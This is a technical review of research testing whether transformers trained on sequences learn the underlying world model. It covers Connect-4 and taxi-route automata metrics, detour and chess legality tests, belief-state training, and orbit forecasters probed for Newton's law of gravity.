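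The proof needs exact agreement after every valid sequence, and nearly exact agreement can leave a predictor very far from the rule. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of the game Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns of n rows until the board is full, and nobody wins by getting four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Now take a predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states in which no column is full is

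$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

In all of these states, any column the predictor picks is legal, although it has no information about the board.

The predictor errs mostly in the few states where the number of discs matters. If it generates all 7,000 moves needed to fill the board, the game is legal only if it picks each column exactly 1,000 times, which has a probability of about 1 in 94 billion.

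### Telling states apart

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows why a better test has to look at the continuations that are valid after a sequence. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton exists for a language if and only if the sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two states of the smallest automaton, at least one continuation is valid from one state but not the other.

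That continuation may be long. In the 1,000-row game, an empty board and a board with a single disc allow the same sequences for the next 999 moves. Their legal moves can first differ at the thousandth, and only if the previous 999 discs all went into the column where the second board started with a disc.

Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are valid from both states the *interior* of the pair. The *boundary* contains the shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second:

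$$\text{boundary}(q_1, q_2) = \{\, x \in L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2) : \text{every shorter beginning of } x \text{ is in the interior} \,\}$$

If two states allow many of the same continuations, a predictor that treats them as one state will rarely make a mistake on the next token. To detect the error, a test has to extend far enough to include continuations that are valid from only one of the two states.

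A game with two columns, L and R, and two rows is small enough to work out by hand. After the opening L, the left column has one space and the right column has two. After the opening R, the left column has two and the right has one. The interior is L, R, LR and RL. The boundary is RR, LRR and RLR, which are valid only after L because each puts two discs into the right column. RRL is also valid only after L, but it is not in the boundary because its first two moves, RR, already distinguish the states.

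Two faulty predictors both stop after four moves. One always accepts both columns. The other rejects a column only if the last two discs both went into it, so it overlooks a full column whose two discs were not played consecutively. It still gives the exact list of legal moves after 9 of the 13 possible unfinished games, and all its errors are about where the last disc can go.

The *distinction* metrics compare sequences that lead to different states, such as L and R. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the predictor accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. The predictor that accepts everything has a recall of 0. The other predictor accepts RR only after the first sequence but accepts LRR and RLR after both, so its recall is 1/3. Precision is the share of the predictor's own boundary that separates the states. The other predictor's boundary contains only RR,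 which does separate them, so its precision is 1.

The *compression* metric compares sequences that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL. Every continuation should be valid after both or after neither, so a pair scores 1 if the predictor's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The second predictor accepts LL after LR but rejects it after RL, so it scores 0 on this pair.

| Predictor | Compression (LR, RL) | Distinction precision (L, R) | Distinction recall (L, R) |
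|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts both columns | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Rejects a column after two discs in a row | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

A predictor that ignores the past compresses perfectly, so compression means little without distinction.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took records of taxi trips in Manhattan from early 2014 and built a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The records give only each trip's start and end points, so the researchers generated the routes themselves. They made one set with the shortest route for each trip, one with shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one with random walks. Each route is written as its origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as "N" or "SW" and then an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination, because a route may end only at its destination.

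They trained two sizes of transformer on each set and analysed the one that predicted better.

| Training routes | Routes | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

On trips held out from training, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

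The network also scored high on two established tests. The next-token test checks whether the network's top choice is a legal move. The other test uses a *probe*, a small model that learns to read a quantity from another network's internal activations, to identify the current intersection.

| Training routes | Next-token test | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
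| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 on the next-token test are rounded, and no network was perfect. The effect of continuation length is clearest in the random-walk network, whose compression score was 100% when the researchers looked only one move ahead but 50% when they used full continuations.

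Compression is a strict test. For each pair of routes to the same state, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network still accepted every move after the other. One rejected move gave the pair a score of 0. If continuations failed independently, an overall score of 0.50 would mean that about 98% of them passed. The score doesn't distinguish widespread confusion from rare errors.

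The researchers therefore drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and drew the real street wherever a move was legal. Where a move was illegal, they added the new street that let the rest of the route continue longest. Some streets on the random-walk network's map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers.

A network with the right map might still produce an inaccurate reconstructed map if it sometimes output the wrong direction. To test this, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random output errors are an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't rule out a network that has the right map but sometimes tracks its position incorrectly, because its errors would then depend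 on its estimated position.

### Detours

The researchers also forced the networks off their chosen routes. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Probability of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
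| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

In a harsher version, the replacement was the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. With a 75% chance of replacement at each move, the random-walk network completed 51% of its routes. With a 1% chance, the shortest-route network's completion rate fell from 99% to 66%. A shortest route has about 38 moves on average, so a 1% chance at each move should affect about a third of routes. Nearly every route with a detour therefore seems to have failed.

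Random walks probably make better training data because they eventually take every legal turn and reach each intersection in many ways. A network trained on shortest routes gets no practice in continuing after a wrong turn, because those routes never include one. It also can't distinguish a street that doesn't exist from one that no sensible route uses, because neither appears as the correct next token. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes the same problem in chess, where a network trained on strong players' games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

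Part of the gap comes from what the metrics count as correct. A perfect forecaster of shortest routes would give a legal detour zero probability, so by the metrics' definition it couldn't recover the street map. The routes it predicts come from a planner whose rule includes choosing the shortest route.

The amount of data and the size of the network varied too. The random-walk set has 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-route set, and the network trained on it was 17 times larger. But the model trained on routes with traffic did no better than the shortest-route model, even though it used the larger network and 14 times as many tokens. This suggests that the kind of route matters more than the quantity of data. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and championship games of Othello.

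### Logic puzzles

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Each statement in a puzzle, for example that one person sits two seats from another, rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, and a new statement is valid if it is true in at least one of them.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
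|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the seating completely. Yet for 79% of the states tested, it accepted some further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set with the same meaning. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its own table gives 53% for the larger Qwen model.)

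These scores also exaggerate how often the models were wrong. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of clue sets, and a single disagreement gave a score of 0. If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time and its errors were independent, its verdicts for the two clue sets would agree on all five statements about 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. All eight models are more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

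### The threshold and the known automaton

A trained network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice "above zero" has to become "above some threshold". Vafa and colleagues used 1%. This can create failures on its own, because a legal move with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a compression error even though the two forecasts are almost the same. They repeated the tests on smaller samples with other thresholds. These are the scores of the random-walk network:

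| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Lowering the threshold makes the network accept more next steps, which improves compression but eventually ruins distinction. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no network recovers the map at any threshold, but at 0.01% the random-walk network comes much closer than one would expect from the headline score of 0.50. The networks trained on shortest routes never had a distinction recall above 0.34.

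The tester also has to know the automaton to find two sequences that lead to the same state and to check which continuations are valid. That is possible for a street map but not for ordinary English text, which Vafa and colleagues name as their main limitation. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts both metrics to a network's internals by measuring how many active neurons two prompts share. This removes the threshold on output probabilities, but the tester still has to know which prompts lead to the same state.

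Balogh and Jelasity use a different method to avoid the threshold. They call a network *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every valid sequence, so one illegal move disproves soundness. The tester needs only a list of legal moves. They trained 24 networks on chess games, and those trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on held-out games. An opponent then played legal moves against each network, always choosing the move that made an illegal reply most likely.

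None of the 24 networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random. An opponent that played the moves the network considered least likely, as in the harsher taxi test, generally caused illegal moves only about as often as the random one.

Networks trained on human games at first looked better than those trained on random games, the reverse of the taxi result. One network trained on 16 million human games failed less than 40% of the time against the strongest opponent when play began with openings from its training data. When play began from positions reached by 60 random moves, it failed 86% of the time. It had seemed sound largely because it kept the game in familiar positions.

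### A second look at the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the large random-walk network. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection and used the averages to read the taxi's position on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time.

The network also used this information. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to replace the taxi's position with a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections. They had tuned the strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes, but across all suitable scenes the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

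They traced the illegal moves to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can become more active. The network then favours moves that are legal at that other intersection. These moves are often legal at the true position too, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns. The trips used to reconstruct the map were much longer than those in training, typically 32 moves from start to goal instead of 9. The signal was weakest when the taxi had wandered for at least 60 moves and was still far from its goal. Such states made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test.

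The same weakness explains much of the low compression score. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the compression test. In every pair, the network's activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures therefore came from errors on long continuations, not from confusion about where the two routes met. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the test raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, so the weak signal accounts for only part of the shortfall.

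This leaves the original experiment's measurements intact, but it means that a strange reconstructed map doesn't prove that the network's own map is strange. The random-walk network does break the rules on some long routes, so it isn't an extensional match. The original diagnosis is better supported for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read position with at least 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17% in the one trained with traffic.

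### Training for compact states

Other researchers have tried to make networks track the state better by changing the training. They aim for a *belief state*, a summary of the past that contains everything useful for predicting the whole future. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that neither next-token training nor training on several tokens at once guarantees a belief state. A transformer can look up any earlier token when it makes a prediction. If the first token of a text determines the tenth, the network can look up the first token at the ninth position, so its internal states between those two positions need not contain that information.

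*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that, in the ideal case, adding a second task to next-token prediction is enough to make the network's internal state a belief state. In the second task, a small helper network predicts the next internal state from the current one and the next token. If both predictions are exact, the current state is enough to generate the rest of the sequence by repeatedly generating a token and updating the state.

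The same work tested this on the random-walk taxi data, and all the networks scored 100% on the next-token test. The effective rank in the table is roughly the number of independent dimensions the internal states use. The detours are random with a probability of 75%.

| Training | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens at once | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
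| Next token and next internal state | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

The network with ordinary training did better than Vafa and colleagues' network, which scored 0.50 on compression and completed 74% of routes with detours. Their network was probably undertrained, since it made only one pass through the data and this one made six. Training on several tokens at once (middle row) left compression unchanged but made the network much better at handling detours, so compression is an imperfect guide to robustness.

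Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks and found that training to predict the next internal state mainly improved the network's representation of which intersection each street leads to. They could read the correct intersection from the network for 95% of moves, up from 82%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that another training method improved robustness to detours on the harder shortest-route data.

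### Inferring transitions that never appear

The random walks covered the streets so thoroughly that a network could learn each street separately. Someone who understands a map can also infer a connection that nobody has shown them. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tested for this ability in artificial worlds with 1,024 arbitrarily numbered states and a few actions. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 1 to state 2, "right" must lead from 2 back to 1. Detkov and Thomson left 5% of the transitions out of training, all of which could be deduced from the other transitions and the world's law.

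One of two groups of networks trained on two-action paths received the true state after the first action as an input, as in ordinary next-step training. These networks learned every transition in their training data but did no better than chance on the transitions left out. A network with 17 times as many parameters also failed on the missing transitions, as did one trained for longer. Of the networks' wrong answers on missing transitions, 64% were the result of a different action from the same state.

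For the second group, the researchers hid the intermediate state from the input but kept everything else the same. These networks got an average of 96% of the missing transitions right under three laws: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, and one action equals two others in succession. A network given the true intermediate state can store each transition as a separate fact, but when that state is hidden, it has to use the result of one action as the starting point for the next, so the stored facts must be consistent with each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks also learned to find paths when the true path was hidden, and Gray's networks recovered missing entries of a cellular automaton only when they trained through several lines.

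Hiding the state helped with only some of the laws. No network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole loop.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar pattern when they trained language models on the family relations of 512 renamed people. One kind of training sentence named the intermediate person ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Models identified a missing grandparent correctly 73% of the time after training on sentences that left out the intermediate person, and almost never after training on sentences that named her. But the sentences that left her out come close to stating the answer. When the researchers removed paths that came close to stating the answer from the equivalent artificial world, accuracy fell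 from 92% to 50%. Neither kind of sentence taught models to infer a child from a parent, perhaps because a parent can have several children.

Some missing transitions can be inferred only from other missing transitions, which a network has to infer first. In worlds where the order of actions doesn't matter, networks trained on two-action paths with hidden states got 95% of transitions right when one round of inference was enough. Accuracy fell to 49% for transitions that needed two rounds, 15% for three and 5% for four. Training on four-action paths raised two-round accuracy to 95%, but accuracy on the transitions that needed the most rounds levelled off at about 20%.

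## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts and the law of gravity

A street map consists of thousands of separate facts, so a network can get most of them right and a few wrong. Planetary orbits all follow from one short law, which makes them a cleaner test of whether a network learns the rule by forecasting. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to forecast simulated orbits and then tested whether it had learned the force that produces them.

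### Forecasting invented solar systems

Each training sequence describes an invented solar system, with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. It lists the positions of the star and the planets in a flat plane, every week or every six months. The researchers left out the planets' pull on each other because planets are much lighter than the star. The training set had 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens, and the transformer had 109 million parameters. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

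On systems held out from training, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, which by itself gives an R² of about 0.998 on these data. In free running, its error at the longest horizon was still roughly 1,000 times smaller, though that figure is very uncertain. (The paper's table gives this horizon as 100 steps and its text as 10.)

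For weekly positions, the straight-line forecast would be a harder baseline to beat. Around a star like the Sun, that forecast misses a planet at the Earth's distance by about the width of one bin, and a planet at Jupiter's distance by about a twenty-seventh of a bin. Learning gravity would therefore do little to reduce a network's one-step training error on weekly positions of the outer planets. The long forecasts are better evidence that the network learned how orbits curve, because Jupiter covers about a sixth of its orbit in 100 weeks.

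### The inductive bias probe

Someone who understands orbits can learn a new fact about them from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the *inductive bias probe*. It relies on *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained network a little further on a small new dataset. The steps are:

1. Choose the state that the network should have learned, such as a position on a map.
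2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Ask this copy for the labels of new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the original network each time.

Since the labels depend only on the state, a network that had learned the state should give the same answer to any two sequences that lead to the same state. Its answers for different states should often differ. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m̂_D(x) the answer after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two measures are

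$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

where R stands for respecting the state and D for distinguishing states. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only about 0.5. The researchers therefore rescale both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

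### Positions along a line

The probe is easiest to understand using a walk along a line with five positions. Each token is a step left, a step right or a pause, and the state is the current position. A learner that tracked the position would need only five labels, one for each position, and the fine-tuning data contain 100 labels.

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network, each with and without earlier training to predict the next move. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, and the two Mamba designs work similarly.

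| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Training on next moves helped every network give consistent answers for the same position, but none scored close to 1. Scores were high for lines with only two positions and fell as the researchers added more. The transformer scored lowest throughout.

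The networks partly grouped positions by their legal moves. On a line of five, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and only the two ends differ. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for pairs with different ones. Mamba's figures were 0.76 and 0.93. The researchers found the same tendency in networks trained on the board game Othello.

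All five networks had chosen a legal move 100% of the time before fine-tuning. Much as in the Connect-4 game, a predictor can do this without tracking the state, in this case by always pausing. The low probe scores could mean either that a network had not tracked the position or that it had and fine-tuning failed to use it.

### The probe on orbits

An orbit's state is a set of continuous quantities, so two sequences almost never share exactly the same one. Vafa and colleagues described the state by six numbers, namely the masses of the planet and the star and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. The labels were random linear functions of these numbers. After fine-tuning on each of 100 datasets, they compared the answers for pairs of new sequences using

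$$\hat I(x, x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\big(\hat m_D(x) - \hat m_D(x')\big)^2\big]$$

which is close to zero when the answers are nearly always the same. They then computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that received the six numbers directly. If the transformer had generalised from the same state, its values would have matched the oracle's. They didn't. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

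Unlike the version for the line, this version of the probe depends on how the tester describes the state. Whether two walkers on the line stand at the same position doesn't depend on how the positions are numbered. But a function that is linear in a planet's velocity becomes a complicated curve when written in terms of the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit. A network that stored orbits as ellipses could have the same information as one that stored Newton's variables and still do badly with 100 examples, because the functions it had to learn were simple only in Newton's variables.

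### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output the gravitational force itself. Newton's law gives its size as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r the distance between them and G a constant. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. The arrows it produced at the other points were poor.

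In a larger experiment, the researchers looked only at the size of the force. They fine-tuned the transformer on about 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 more. They then applied *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. The program could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions.

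| Sample | Formula for the transformer's predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Planets in these data have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the formula for sample 2 is practically constant at 0.54. The search program was able to find Newton's law, since it did so on all five samples for an oracle with access to the true state.

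Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test points, so they were samples of one fixed function. If that function had followed any simple law, the regression should have found similar formulas each time. It found five unrelated formulas, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

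The oracle stored the training cases and, for each new state, averaged the forces of the two most similar ones. This lookup table contains no law of gravity, yet symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its outputs. The test therefore measures how accurate the force predictions are, and passing it doesn't show that a predictor uses the law.

The oracle also received the planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly have inferred. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but so is its resistance to acceleration, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit. The forces on them can differ by a factor of 10,000 in these data. To address this, Vafa and colleagues added two labelled points from every test orbit to the fine-tuning data. Two points are enough to calculate the constant factor for that orbit, but the network would have had to store a separate factor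 for each of 1,000 orbits.

A further experiment largely answers this objection. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses that circle their common centre of mass. The lighter body has the larger orbit, so the positions reveal both masses. Symbolic regression still gave the wrong force law, proportional to m₁/exp(r), and the inductive bias probe still gave poor results.

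Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received an orbit of 450 points with the force at 10 of them and had to fill in the missing forces, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well behind the best ones.

### Coordinates as unrelated symbols

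Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the transformer received the coordinates. Each of the 7,000 bins was a separate token that started with a random list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*. The embeddings of neighbouring bins were therefore initially no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network had to learn from the data which bins lie next to each other.

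They examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The probe's R² was about 0.86, so the embeddings capture the rough layout of space but lose much of the fine detail. When they drew a circular orbit using the embeddings, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't reliably compute distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

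To see when such a map forms, they trained small transformers on points moving back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was approximately

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, \frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The improvement slowed in larger experiments, and using fewer bins helped more than enlarging the embeddings.

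Giving the network continuous coordinates avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was likely because, with continuous coordinates, small errors built up in free running until the planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. It then forecast better than the best token-based network at every training set size. Without the noise, it could do worse than the token-based network when training data were plentiful, as they were in the original experiment.

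### Ellipses or forces

Continuous coordinates alone didn't produce a network from which the force could be read precisely. Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its current position and velocity, and two successive positions are enough to estimate velocity. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the *context length*, the number of past positions available to the network. They used linear probes to read either the force or the parameters of the ellipse, including its orientation and the lengths of its axes.

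| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The researchers call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The long-context network made more accurate forecasts, which the researchers attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Choosing between these networks by forecast error would therefore have meant picking the one with the less readable force.

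These results show that a standard transformer can develop a precise internal representation of the force without having the law built in. Earlier successes relied on stronger assumptions. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

Two positions were enough only because every star in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest star pulls ten times as hard as the lightest at the same distance. The same two positions can lead to different next positions, so the network needs at least a third to infer how strongly the star pulls. A two-position context would therefore fail on the original problem even if the network had learned Newton's law perfectly. Liu and colleagues also used one time interval instead of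 two.

### Kepler's account as a rule

An ellipse can predict more than Liu and colleagues suggest when they describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that effectively memorises its training distribution. In a plane, five numbers fix an orbit and its timing: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, the period, and the planet's place on the orbit at one moment. These are enough to compute every later position. Newton's account also uses five numbers, two each for position and velocity and one for the strength of the star's pull. Each set can be calculated from the other.

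*Curve fitting* better describes a method that works directly from a planet's apparent positions in the sky. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two imagined devices that predict where Mars will appear. One fits a curve to the recorded angles. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the angle from those positions. A network that encodes the ellipse accurately is closer to the second device.

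For these data, the two accounts also make the same predictions. A planet bound to a single star and subject only to that star's gravity moves in an exact ellipse, and *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) derives the inverse-square force from Kepler's laws by geometry. Both training sets left out the pull between planets, so forecasts of orbits like those in training could not distinguish a correct Keplerian predictor from a correct Newtonian one.

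Even the procedure that generated the data was different in the two studies. Liu and colleagues produced their orbits by applying the force in small steps. Vafa and colleagues describe simulating theirs with Newton's laws of motion, but their appendix says that they computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation,

$$M = E - e \sin E$$

In this equation, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, M is an angle that grows steadily with time, and E is an angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse. The program that generated the training data therefore computed orbits using Kepler's laws. A network that fitted an ellipse and moved the planet along it would have used nearly the same procedure as that program.

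Kepler's account even yields the strength of the pull. If a is half the length of the ellipse and T the period, the planet's acceleration at distance r is

$$\frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{T^2 r^2}$$

A network that encoded these three quantities would have every input to the inverse-square law except the planet's own mass. It might still have no component that computes a force, because forecasting an ellipse doesn't require one. Kepler's account can't handle paths that aren't ellipses, such as that of a planet with a heavy neighbour.

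### What a readable force adds

A force probe can succeed because of accurate forecasting alone. Let r_t be the planet's position at step t, a_t its acceleration and Δt the time between steps. For short steps,

$$r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1} \approx a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

If a network's activations contain its forecast and the last two positions, a linear probe can do this subtraction itself. The straight-line forecast leaves out the acceleration, so any predictor that consistently improves on it must capture some of that acceleration, whatever method it uses.

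The subtraction is very sensitive to error. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' data, the right-hand side is 0.04. A forecast error of 0.0126, just over 1% of the radius, reduces the R² of the acceleration to 0.9. An R² of 0.999 requires an error about ten times smaller. The difference between the two networks' force scores may therefore come partly from how precisely the probe can read the last two positions from each network.

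But subtraction can't explain the whole result. On the tightest and most elongated orbits, a planet at its closest approach moves so far in one step that subtraction gives only about a fifth of the true acceleration. Forces are largest at closest approach and count heavily in R², so a score of 0.999 suggests that the short-context network represented something closer to the instantaneous force.

Another possible explanation is that a linear probe could assemble the force from the many ways the network's layers transform the planet's current position. The force depends only on that position because all the stars have the same mass. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the score this explains.

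Subtraction would be much less useful in the original experiment, because the acceleration of a planet like the Earth amounts to about one bin in a week, and for planets further out it is lost to rounding. Being able to read the force from that network would be more informative, since the network would have had to combine many positions to obtain it.

### Absent or hard to reach

The first force experiment was an easier test than it seems. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. The Earth's orbit is almost circular, so the correct arrow there always points at the Sun and has a length close to 1. A network could produce that arrow from the planet's position alone, without Newton's law. The network's poor arrows therefore suggest that fine-tuning failed to make use of even the position, so they are weak evidence about whether the network had learned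 the law of gravity in particular.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits and used a linear probe to read the force without changing the network. They compared this with fine-tuning on 50 test sets outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
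|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82 |

After full fine-tuning, the network's predicted force on Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so it pointed roughly away from the Sun. The deeper layers had changed most, and the planet's speed and distance had become harder to read from them. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and the researchers suggest that this made the network more likely to discard quantities still needed for other systems.

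This explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five laws less well, because Vafa and colleagues drew star masses from the full range for that experiment. The two results compared in the table also differ in both method and data. The linear probe learned from 10,000 held-out systems that resembled the varied training data, whereas the fine-tuned network learned from the narrow set, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

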